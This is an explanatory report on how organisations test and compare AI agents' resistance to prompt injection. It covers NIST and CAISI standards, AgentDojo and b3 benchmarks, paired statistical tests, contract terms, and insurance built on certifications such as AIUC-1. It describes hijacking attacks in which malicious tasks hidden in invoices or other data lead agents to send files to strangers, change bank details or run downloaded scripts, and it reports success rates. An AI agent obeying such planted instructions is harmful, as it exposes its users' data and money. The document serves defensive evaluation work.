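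Two newer NIST projects have different aims. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for organisations to design their own evaluations, and comments are due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST is also launching a programme called AITE, which will test models on data they can't have seen in training. That would prevent vendors from preparing for the questions. However, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, AITE will start with models that process images and text, not with agent security.

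Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. CAISI asked the public for information on agent security in January 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions established protections, such as least privilege, and newer ones, such as teaching a model to rank some instructions above others. A month later, CAISI started the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. These are areas of work, so a product can't yet pass or fail them.

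### What CAISI's hijacking tests add

CAISI's first hijacking tests, published in January 2025, used a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024, so the results are out of date, but the design is still useful. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

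The red team wrote its attacks using a random selection of the workspace tasks, then measured the rise from 11% to 81% described earlier on workspace tasks it had set aside. Testing on the same tasks would have shown only that the attacks worked on the tasks they were tuned for. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know a buyer's system in detail.

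CAISI then made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Some tasks were much harder than others, which held the average down. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked, but getting it to steal a large amount of data worked much less often.

CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, added new malicious tasks and published the improved code. A vendor that quotes an AgentDojo score should therefore say which version it used.

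CAISI's more recent evidence comes from the 2026 competition by Dziemian and colleagues, for which it helped design the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that security didn't rise uniformly with capability, so a buyer can't assume the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

### From an outcome to a pass mark

Suppose the company choosing an invoice agent starts with the Cyber AI Profile. Among the measures that security staff need to take, Megas and colleagues include "securing the AI systems from adversarial inputs". A bidder could hardly fail that as a requirement, because it doesn't specify the inputs or what counts as secure. The company has to turn it into something that an agent can fail:

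| Step | For the invoice agent | What NIST supplies | What the buyer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Secure the agent from adversarial inputs and limit its permissions | The wording, and a draft priority for permissions | The decision to apply it to this purchase |
| Requirement | Whatever an invoice contains, the agent must not send files to a stranger or change a supplier's bank details | General advice on least privilege | The forbidden results and the configuration |
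| Test | Ordinary invoices with malicious tasks hidden in them | The pattern and code of CAISI's tests | Realistic invoices, attacks and the number of tries |
| Evidence | Permission list, tool calls, outgoing mail and changes to the ledger | Names of relevant controls, and draft reporting practices | The exact records and how recent they must be |
| Pass mark | No breach in 1,500 attacks, and 98% of ordinary invoices entered correctly | Nothing | The acceptable risk and the confidence required |

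For evidence, the Cyber AI Profile refers to controls in SP 800-53. PR.AA-05 refers to AC-6 (least privilege), and ID.IM-02 refers to CA-8 (penetration testing). Many vendors' security teams know these codes, so a buyer can use them to request records. But CA-8 leaves blanks for how often to test and which systems to include. Until NIST publishes an overlay for agents that could fill these in, the buyer might write "every quarter, and after any change of model" and "the agent with its mail and ledger tools connected".

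The pass mark of 1,500 attacks comes from the company's tolerance for risk. Suppose it expects 50 malicious invoices a year and will accept one breach every ten years, which is one breach in 500 attacks, or 0.2%. By the rule of three, an agent that gets through 1,500 independent attacks without a breach probably has a breach rate below 0.2%, at least for attacks like those in the test. A company that could tolerate one breach a year would need only 150 attacks. Two sensible buyers could therefore start from the same NIST outcome and set pass marks that differ by a factor of ten.

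A strict pass mark also rejects good agents. An agent with a true breach rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would have a 78% chance of at least one breach in 1,500 attacks, and so of failing. The company could allow one breach, but it would then need about 2,400 attacks for the same confidence, and the good agent would still fail more than two thirds of the time. Making the test both strict and fair would take many more attacks.

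Permissions are easier to check, since a few test emails can confirm that the mail server rejects any address that isn't on the supplier list. The company can also run test changes to bank details to confirm that the ledger requires a person to approve them. This is a good practical reason to give least privilege a high priority, as Megas and colleagues do. The attack test is still necessary, because an agent could send one supplier's prices to another supplier on the list, or persuade a clerk to approve a false change.

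The second part of the pass mark sets a minimum for benign task completion. The buyer also chooses this number, here 98%, and should base it on how many invoices the staff can enter by hand.

### What "aligned with NIST" can mean

A vendor that calls its product "aligned with NIST" may have matched its features to the AI Risk Management Framework, used the draft Cyber AI Profile to plan improvements, or followed AI 800-2 when running a benchmark. Only the last involves testing the product, and the product could still have scored poorly.

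Suppose two vendors adopt least privilege as a target. One has already limited its agent to the folders it needs. The other's agent can still open everything, but the vendor plans to change that next year. Both have used the framework properly, and both could call themselves aligned. But a vendor that claims in December 2026 to meet NIST's overlay for agents is claiming to meet an unpublished document. NIST also doesn't endorse products in these documents. The Cyber AI Profile contains a notice that identifying a product does not imply a recommendation or endorsement.

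A defender of the frameworks could reply that NIST never meant voluntary, adaptable outcomes to rank products. The latest draft, TEVV-Athlon, supports this view. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, and Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomes it as a change for leaders who rely on checklists. Adaptability helps a hospital and a bank that face different risks, but it also means their results won't be comparable unless they agree on the same test.

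The reply is right about the frameworks, but it doesn't support the vendor's claim. If buyers can't use the outcomes to rank products, alignment with them is no reason to prefer one bidder. A buyer can still make the claim useful by asking for the document's name and version, the outcomes the vendor has achieved so far, and the evidence for each. Whether alignment helps satisfy a law is a separate question.

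NIST does compare AI systems that it has tested. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. NIST based that comparison on attacks, not on a profile. NIST isn't entirely neutral between countries, since its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks. A buyer choosing between an American and a Chinese model should therefore look at the attacks and success rates behind the ratio, as with any other publisher's score.

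## Running the same test on every bidder

A buyer who can't compare two published scores can run the same test on both products. This takes more work than reading a leaderboard, but the buyer can choose attacks, settings and a definition of a breach that fit their own office.

Some rules for such tests already exist. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and testing labs, has issued advice on product tests since 2008. The June draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) covers products that protect agents, such as guardrails. AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September, according to its *Documents* page. Employees of several vendors helped write the draft, but most of its advice favours a demanding test. Much of the advice also works for comparing finished agents.

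### The choices and their costs

Suppose the company from the earlier examples has two bidders for its invoice agent, A and B. It could set up the test like this:

| Step | Choice for the invoice agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define the forbidden outcomes | A file reaches a stranger, or a supplier's bank details change without approval | Managers have to agree on the list, and the test will ignore any harm they leave out |
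| Fix the agent, tools and permissions | The version and settings each bidder would deliver, connected to a copy of the mail server and ledger | Engineers have to build the copy |
| Draw the attack tasks | 600 malicious invoices and emails, of many distinct kinds | Specialists need time to write them |
| Draw the benign tasks | 400 ordinary invoices, chosen at random from last year's, with invented names and figures | Staff have to work out the correct entry for each |
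| Hide some attacks | Bidders see 200 of the 600 | Those 200 can't count towards the decision |
| Set the tries and the attacker's budget | One try per task, because the company mainly fears mass mailings | The result says little about a patient attacker |
| Check outcomes from system state | Outgoing mail, files and the ledger, before and after each run | Somebody has to write the checks and review unclear cases |
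| Fix the decision rule | The lowest expected yearly cost of breaches and unfinished work | The company may dislike the winner |
| Log every run | Attacks, tool calls, guardrail verdicts, times and final state | Storage, and care with confidential material |

The definition of a breach should not depend on how a product prevents one. Under AMTSO's draft, a product that stops the outgoing email deserves the same credit as one that removes the hidden instruction from the invoice, if both protect the user equally well. A company buying a finished agent should also give credit when the model itself refuses, but a company buying only a guardrail should leave those refusals out of the guardrail's score.

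An attack belongs in the test only if it can work. Under the draft, testers try each attack with the security product switched off, ideally both before and after the main test. Suppose 100 of the 400 hidden attacks send files to a test server that has crashed. Those attacks can't breach any agent, so an agent breached 20 times would have a measured breach rate of 5%, but its rate against the 300 working attacks would be 6.7%. A company often can't switch off the defences inside a finished agent, but it can try the attacks on a deliberately weak agent with the same tools.

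The attacks must also suit both products equally. If the specialists refine all their attacks against A, A will probably look worse than it should. They could instead develop half against each product and then run the whole set on both. Human attackers who adapt as they go can't use identical attacks on both products, so the company should give them the same goals and the same number of hours for each. They should alternate between the products, because they will learn as they work.

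Between runs, the company should restore the mailbox, the ledger and the agent's memory to their starting state. Otherwise an agent that remembers one malicious invoice may treat the next one differently, and the results will depend on the order of the tasks. The company should keep the agent's memory between runs only when testing an attack that plants something there for later.

The draft recommends that the benign tasks include legitimate work that looks risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data. For the invoice agent, this could be an invoice from a supplier who really has changed banks. The company should report results on these tasks separately from the random sample, since a test full of unusual invoices would understate how much everyday work the agent can finish.

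Finally, the company needs a rule for unclear results before it sees any. AMTSO's draft has a category for runs that a tester can't classify, for example because the logging failed. If A had 12 such runs on top of 20 confirmed breaches, its real total could be as high as 32, which might erase its lead over B. The company could rerun each unclear task once and count any that remain unclear as breaches. It should also count a run as a breach if the model remarks on a suspicious instruction but the harmful action still goes ahead, although the draft puts such runs in a separate category.

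### The same 400 attacks on both products

Suppose the company runs the 400 hidden attacks on both agents and gets these results:

| | Breach of B | No breach of B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breach of A | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No breach of A | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

A's breach rate is 5% and B's is 8%. If the company treats these as two separate samples, it can divide the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. With a combined rate of 6.5%, this gives:

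*z* = (0.08 − 0.05) / √(2 × 0.065 × 0.935 / 400) ≈ 1.7

A result needs a *z* of about 2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this comparison doesn't establish that A is safer. But it wastes information, because both agents faced the same attacks. The 12 attacks that breached both agents and the 360 that breached neither don't favour either one. Only the other 28 do, and if the agents were equally secure, each of those would be as likely to breach A as B. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results like these, compares the two counts:

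*z* = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3

This difference is statistically significant. With only 28 informative tasks, an exact calculation is safer, and it gives a 3.6% probability of a split at least this uneven if the bidders did not really differ. Pairing also narrows the margin of error for the three-point difference from 3.4 percentage points to 2.6, so the plausible range is 0.4 to 5.6 points.

Pairing requires no extra runs, only a log that identifies each task. The company should commit to the paired test before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose whichever method favors the answer it prefers.

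Near-copies of one attack can distort this test too, so the company should record each attack's family and check whether A's lead depends on a single family.

### When the safer agent finishes less work

Suppose A finishes 78% of the ordinary invoices and B finishes 91%. A has fewer breaches but leaves more work for the staff, perhaps because its guardrail stops harmless emails. To choose between them, the company has to estimate how much a breach and an unfinished invoice would each cost.

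Say it receives 10,000 ordinary invoices and 50 malicious ones a year. If the test rates hold in use, A will leave 2,200 invoices unfinished and suffer 2.5 breaches a year on average, while B will leave 900 unfinished and suffer four. Choosing A therefore means 1,300 more unfinished invoices and 1.5 fewer breaches. A is the cheaper choice if:

cost of a breach > (1,300 / 1.5) × cost of an unfinished invoice

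In other words, a breach has to cost at least 867 times as much as an unfinished invoice. If a clerk's time costs $5 per invoice, the break-even point is about $4,300:

| Average cost of a breach | Yearly cost with A | Yearly cost with B | Cheaper agent |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $1,000 | $13,500 | $8,500 | B |
| $4,333 | $21,800 | $21,800 | Neither |
| $50,000 | $136,000 | $204,500 | A |

The break-even point is uncertain because the difference in breach rates is uncertain. If the true difference is 5.6 points, A becomes worthwhile once a breach costs about $2,300, but if it is only 0.4 points, a breach would have to cost about $31,000. A company that expects to lose $1,000 per breach should choose B in either case, and one that expects to lose $50,000 should choose A. A company whose expected loss falls between the two break-even points can't decide from this test alone, and could run more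 attacks or choose on price.

These figures also hold only if real attackers succeed as often as the testers did. If they succeed a tenth as often, the break-even point rises to about $43,000, and even the company with $50,000 at stake would have only a slight reason to prefer A.

Unfinished invoices also differ in how much staff time they take. Testers following AMTSO's draft would distinguish work that a product blocks from work for which it requests approval. If A mostly asks a clerk to confirm an email, each invoice may take a few seconds instead of a few minutes. But a clerk who gets 40 requests a day may start approving them without reading, so the company should check whether each request gives enough information for a sensible decision.

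A's breach rate might also rise above B's if its vendor relaxed the guardrail until A finished 91% of the invoices. The company could let each bidder submit a strict and a relaxed configuration before the hidden test begins. This would double the number of runs, but it would show whether A is a better product or just has stricter settings.

### What a free test can replace

A company that can't afford all this can start with an open test such as the b3 benchmark, which tests the language model inside an agent. Lakera developed b3 with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking Agent Backbones*). Each test case, called a threat snapshot, freezes an imaginary agent at one moment and gives the model everything it would see then, with an attack inserted. A snapshot of the invoice agent might begin just after it opens a malicious invoice, and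 the test would check whether the model's next output calls the email tool.

Lakera collected the attacks through a game. It recruited 947 users, randomly assigned each to one of seven models and had them attack ten imaginary agents. The users wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful ones on all seven models and selected 210 of the strongest, 21 for each agent. They then tested 34 models, running each attack five times at each of three defence levels, for a total of 3,150 scored runs per model.

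Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on was the most secure, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Reasoning made most models more secure but made two of the smallest less secure. F5 later found the opposite effect for Grok 4.20, so the benefit of reasoning isn't a general rule. Without reasoning, larger models were not significantly more secure than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th.

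Closed models generally did better than open-weight ones. Bazinska and colleagues caution that providers usually add safeguards to closed models, while the open-weight models had none, so the test partly compared models alone with complete services. Because all these models date from 2025 or earlier, the method is now more useful than the ranking.

The models' ranking also depended on the type of attack. A company buying an invoice agent should therefore look at the scores for indirect attacks that trigger tool calls, rather than the overall score.

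Anyone can run b3 for free, but the public version leaves out the strongest attacks, which the researchers withheld to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. On a scale where 0 means the attack failed and 1 means it fully succeeded, the withheld attacks averaged 0.56 and the public ones 0.18. A vendor that quotes a result from the public version has taken a much easier test, and an outsider can't use that version to reproduce the published scores.

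The published margins of error account for variation between repeated runs of the same attacks, but not for the choice of attacks. The researchers checked the effect of that choice separately and found that the ranking was robust, with attack quality making the most difference.

Like any test of the model alone, b3 leaves out permissions and other outside defences. It also doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to open a malicious document. It doesn't measure usefulness or speed either, so a model could score well and still be poor at entering invoices. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend weighing security against performance on the buyer's own kind of work.

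Open tests exist for guardrails too. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes any-guardrail, a free tool for trying out open-source ones. Some showed promise at detecting prompt injection, but there were critical gaps in protecting function calls, the requests an agent sends to its tools. In the case of the invoice agent, the contracts would leave the company through a function call.

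Open tests are most useful for shortlisting. A company with ten candidates could use b3 to compare their models and drop the weakest, then run its own attacks on the two or three finished agents that remain. It should keep an agent with a weaker model if it has much tighter permissions.

### Tests by outside laboratories

An independent laboratory could save every buyer from repeating the same work. So far, much of the evidence comes from interested parties. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the analyst firm KuppingerCole, finds that few claims about guardrails rest on tests that others could reproduce.

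Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. They used human labels as the correct answers, which avoids the errors of a judge model. But they work for Beijing Caizhi Tech and describe the other three as "competing products", so they appear to have tested their own employer's guardrail. A buyer should ask who chose the test messages and whether the developers had already seen them.

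SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out a more independent test, which the laboratory funds itself. The laboratory considered 18 products, including those of F5, Lakera, DeepKeep and Akamai. The plan has 24 attack scenarios and eight harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as training material about prompt injection. The planned publication date was 20 July 2026, so buyers can check the laboratory's website for the finished reports. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents, and only one scenario deals directly with excessive agency, so the results will be more informative about chat and document-search systems than about agents.

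SecureIQLab's scoring gives a product full marks for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, and 25% for one it only logs. Before any weighting, two quite different products can therefore get the same score:

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks blocked and logged | 70 | 60 |
| Attacks logged but not blocked | 0 | 40 |
| Attacks missed entirely | 30 | 0 |
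| Score out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

Y lets ten more attacks through than X, but its customers can find out about them. A company with a round-the-clock security team might prefer Y, while a small office that never reads its logs should prefer X. AMTSO's draft counts detection separately from prevention, which would show this difference between the products. Buyers should ask SecureIQLab for both counts.

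The testing company NSS Labs has also published a method for testing guardrail products, covering prompt injection, tool use, speed and performance under stress. NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to prepare for them. However, it fits each test to the features the vendor has documented. This is fair to specialised products, but two products may be given different tests, so buyers should compare only the results from the parts that both tests share.

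### How a bidder can spoil the test

Bidders may tune their products to the attacks they have seen. The company in the example can check for this because it chose the 200 disclosed attacks at random, so they should be about as difficult as the 400 hidden ones. Suppose two of the disclosed attacks (1%) breach B, compared with 8% of the hidden ones. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap (*z* is about 3.5), so B's vendor has probably adapted the agent to the examples. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since fixing known weaknesses is useful, but the result on the hidden attacks is a better guide to how B will handle new ones.

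If B runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor receives every hidden attack during the test and could patch the agent before the last run. The company should therefore run these attacks over a short period, mix them with benign tasks and write new ones for the next purchase.

A bidder might also supply a special version for the test, with a stricter guardrail or a more expensive model than customers normally get. Warning signs include settings missing from the public documentation, an unfamiliar version number or unusually slow responses. SecureIQLab tries to prevent this by testing with the vendor's recommended default settings and no custom tuning. The buyer could also purchase an ordinary account without telling the vendor and rerun some of the tasks. Breaches may be too rare to show a difference in a small sample, so the buyer should also compare response times, guardrail verdicts and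 finished invoices.

Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission, a restriction often called a DeWitt clause. This lets the vendor keep bad results from other buyers, though it doesn't mean that the product is weak. The company should read the trial licence before testing and negotiate an exception if it wants to share its results.

Even a laboratory's published results may be incomplete. SecureIQLab lets a vendor withdraw a product only if it is out of scope, it isn't generally available, or the laboratory decides that publication wouldn't serve the public interest. But vendors can apply to withdraw until the end of the dispute period, by which time they have seen their preliminary results. The laboratory lists a product withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published", and a buyer who sees this should ask the vendor why. SecureIQLab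 also sells vendors the right to use results in marketing, and those with good results have the most reason to buy it, so the public reports are a better source than vendors' advertisements.

### Terms to put in the contract

The test protects the company only if the vendor delivers the product that passed. The company could ask for these terms:

- **Version:** The contract names the model, settings and permissions used in the test. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change, or immediate notice of an urgent security fix.
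- **Retests:** The company or a laboratory of its choice may attack a separate copy of the agent every quarter, and after any change that calls for a retest. The vendor keeps the previous version available for 90 days.
- **Records:** The vendor supplies the tool calls and guardrail verdicts for every test run and keeps them for a year.
- **Disclosure:** The company may show the results to insurers, auditors and regulators immediately, and may publish them after the vendor has had 90 days to fix any weakness.
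- **Incidents:** The vendor reports any breach at another customer that could also happen to the company, without naming the customer.
- **Remedies:** If a retest fails, the vendor has 30 days to fix the problem, after which the company may leave without penalty.

Vendors may object to some of these. A vendor that rents its model from another company may not be able to keep an old version running, but it can promise to pass on any notice it receives. Vendors may also worry that publication would help attackers. AMTSO's draft reasonably suggests reporting new weaknesses privately first or removing the dangerous details.

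The contract must also allow for chance when it defines a failed retest. Suppose the company chooses A and agrees that A fails if it has more than 20 breaches in 400 new attacks of the same kind. If A's true breach rate is still 5%, it would fail about 44% of the time. Raising the limit to 27 would cut that to about 5%, but an agent whose breach rate had risen to 7% would then pass almost half the time. A paired comparison of the old and new versions would be fairer to both sides.

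## Using a security score to price insurance

A contract can require a vendor to fix a weak agent, but it may not cover all the costs of a breach. The company that tested bidders A and B might therefore want insurance. It can show its test results to the underwriter, who decides whether to offer a policy and at what price.

### Claims, costs and shared causes

An underwriter has to estimate how often a customer will claim, how much each claim will cost, and how many customers might claim at once. An attack success rate doesn't measure any of these.

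Suppose two companies use the same invoice agent. Each has a policy with a $5,000 deductible, the part of every loss that the customer pays:

| | Wholesaler | Law firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks a year | 200 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 5% |
| Breaches a year, on average | 10 | 0.1 |
| Cost of each breach | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Claims a year, on average | 0 | 0.1 |
| Insurer's expected payments a year | $0 | $49,500 |

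The wholesaler has a hundred times as many breaches as the law firm but never files an insurance claim, because each breach costs less than the deductible. An underwriter who charged both companies the same premium because their agents had the same score would overcharge the wholesaler and probably undercharge the law firm.

The chance of many claims at once matters because an insurer has to be able to pay them all. Say it covers 1,000 agents, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a year, and the average claim is $100,000. It expects 20 claims a year, totaling $2 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 35 in one year is below one in a thousand.

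Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and half of the risk comes from a flaw in it. Each year, each agent has a 1% chance of a claim of its own, and there is a 1% chance that attackers exploit the flaw in all of them. The insurer still averages about 20 claims a year, but about once a century it would get 1,000 claims and owe $100 million. Testers who attack one agent at a time could measure the same attack success rate in both cases.

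Spreading the policies over several models would help, but perhaps less than an insurer hopes, because one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models in the 2026 competition described earlier.

Better evidence would come from records of what the insured agents have in common and what they can do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them, proposed such records in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC suggested tracking how many institutions share a model or platform, how much money an agent can move and how fast, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. The proposal concerns banks and other financial firms, but an insurer could keep the same records for its customers.

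### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, is the most direct attempt so far to connect security tests with insurance. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent to the data its task needs |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection attempts |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
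| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Prepare a plan for security breaches |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse of the agent for cyberattacks |

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. These tests cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's scope, other risks specific to the customer, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and tool calls. No requirement sets a maximum attack success rate, so two certified agents may have very different rates.

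Some of the protections that would matter most to an insurer are optional. Under the standard, tool calls should be covered by a list of approved tools, transaction caps, and logs, but human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control. An invoice agent that changes suppliers' bank details without human approval might therefore still earn the certificate.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the AIUC-1 standard to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in both directions. It lists eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity, runtime containment, and the software supply chain. The standard's July release, published seven weeks later, mentions agent identities and sandboxes only in its supplementary controls. AIUC-1's controls also map to MITRE ATLAS. An underwriter can use these mappings to find risks that the certificate leaves out,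 but they contain no claim rates.

For certification, an outside auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the vendor's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, and BSI also audits operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, during which AIUC's team finds gaps in the vendor's defences, helps close them and then runs the tests.

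An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months if the agent passes its quarterly tests. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, from a company that sells AI security testing, points out that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails one. An insurer should therefore state in the policy whether cover stops at once, continues while the vendor fixes the problem, or costs more at renewal.

### The first insured voice agents

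ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice software, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with insurance based on AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs says that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and that such tests give insurers the "empirical risk profiles" they need.

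The announcement omits the number of tests the agents failed and the policy's price and limit. Even an agent that passed every test could cause claims. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. By the rule of three, an agent that passed 417 independent tests could still have a failure rate of up to 0.7% in that category. A busy telephone agent might have thousands of conversations a day, so the insurer also needs to know how many conversations resemble the tests and what a failure costs.

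Hallucinations make the attack success rate even less useful for pricing. An agent can quote the wrong refund policy to an honest caller, so the number of insurance claims from hallucinations depends on the number of calls rather than the number of attackers. An underwriter should therefore ask for AIUC-1's hallucination test results separately.

ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million voice agents, built by customers with their own instructions and tools. It tells these customers that their agents are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished the rest in four weeks. So by ElevenLabs' own account, testing the platform doesn't complete the assessment of each agent built on it. Because the agents share a platform, a single update could also make a fraction of them leak callers' details, and many companies could claim in the same week.

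### Who chooses the agent, the auditor and the test

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, including the certification's scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify its invoice agent with only the ledger connected, then sell it with email connected too. An insurer can name the certified configuration in the policy and charge more, or refuse cover, for anything added to it.

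Zeltser's next concern is that the vendor also chooses the auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged trust in SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data. AIUC's separate technical tests limit the harm from a lenient audit, since an auditor can't change their results. However, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, and the auditor's rigour matters more for those.

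The most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's description, AIUC also tests defences that its own team helped to repair, which is another conflict of interest.

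AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance. It advised the Financial Stability Board that certificates should inform an institution's judgment but never replace it, and that relying on a few assessors or test methods could cause "correlated false confidence". This warning also applies to AIUC-1. If its tests miss a weakness, every certified agent may have it, and the insurer may have offered discounted coverage for all of them.

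### How much AIUC could lose

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears.

Insurers must carry most of the risk on AIUC's largest policies. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million when it launched in July 2025. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC's policies would cover losses of up to $50 million, with backing from insurers it didn't name. A single claim for the full amount would have cost more than three times what AIUC had raised.

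Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC works as a managing general agent and isn't a licensed insurer. A managing general agent prices and issues policies on behalf of an insurer, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such insurer, and says that AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn more if claims are low. Milliman explains that agreements between insurers and managing general agents often include a share of profits or a commission that changes with claims, so that both sides benefit from avoiding losses.

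Sharing in the insurer's profit can still give AIUC only a weak incentive to refuse risky agents. Suppose AIUC kept 20% of a $100,000 premium as commission and also received 10% of the insurer's profit across all its policies. If AIUC certified an agent with expected claims of $90,000, the insurer would keep the other $80,000 of the premium and lose $10,000 on average. AIUC would earn $20,000 in commission and lose $1,000 of its profit share, so it would gain $19,000 from an agent that the insurer should have refused.

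These terms are invented, and AIUC's real agreement may be stricter. AIUC also has a longer-term reason to be careful, because an insurer that keeps losing money can end the arrangement. But a lenient test may not show up in claims for years. How far AIUC's reply can be relied on depends on what share of each loss AIUC pays, whether it has to return commission after a bad year, and how much it earns from certification.

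### What other insurers cover

Some specialist insurers also assess AI systems before covering them. In April 2025, Armilla launched a liability policy for AI, backed by Chaucer and other underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market (Armilla, 2025). Armilla has since raised the maximum cover to $25 million. Each policy includes an assessment of the customer's AI system, and Armilla says it draws on more than 500 earlier evaluations. Those evaluations would be much more useful for pricing if Armilla matched them with later claims.

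Armilla argues that ordinary policies often don't make clear whether they cover AI failures, a problem it calls "silent AI cover". Three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked US regulators to let them restrict their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global, which cites the Financial Times. These requests don't mean that any particular policy excludes AI claims, so a company has to read its own policy to find out. A cheaper policy may reflect a broad exclusion rather than a good security score.

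Even specialist cover may be split between policies. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes up to $10 million of cyber cover from Chaucer, for losses such as data breaches and ransomware, and a separate AI liability policy of $25 million or more through Armilla. If a malicious invoice makes the agent send out the contracts folder, the company would probably claim on the cyber policy. It might have to claim on the AI policy if the agent misreads an honest invoice and pays the wrong supplier. Before buying, the company should describe both cases to the insurer and ask which policy would cover each.

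A prompt injection score is mainly relevant to the first case. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, lists algorithmic errors, hallucinations and model drift (changes in a model's performance over time) among the risks Armilla covers. None of these risks requires an attacker. Insurance Business gives the example of iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a lawsuit over discrimination by AI, a claim that a test of resistance to malicious documents could not have predicted.

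### Evidence from ratings of whole companies

Insurers already use security scores for ordinary cyber insurance, so we can see what good evidence for such a score looks like. Bitsight has rated companies since 2011 using data it collects from outside them, such as how quickly they install security updates. A higher rating is meant to indicate better security.

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compared these ratings with insurance records from 2018 to 2021. The study covered 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber insurance through Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, with almost 16,000 company-years of data. An incident was a malicious attack that led the company to notify its insurer or make a claim. The incident rate was 2.35% a year, or roughly 375 incidents in all.

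The researchers took each company's rating at the start of the year and counted the incidents that followed. The right-hand column below shows what their results could mean for a price, if companies in the top band had a 1.5% claim rate and every claim cost $200,000:

| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top band | Expected claims cost per company per year |
|---|---:|---:|
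| 750 or more | 1.0 | $3,000 |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 | $3,300 |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 | $4,500 |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 | $9,600 |
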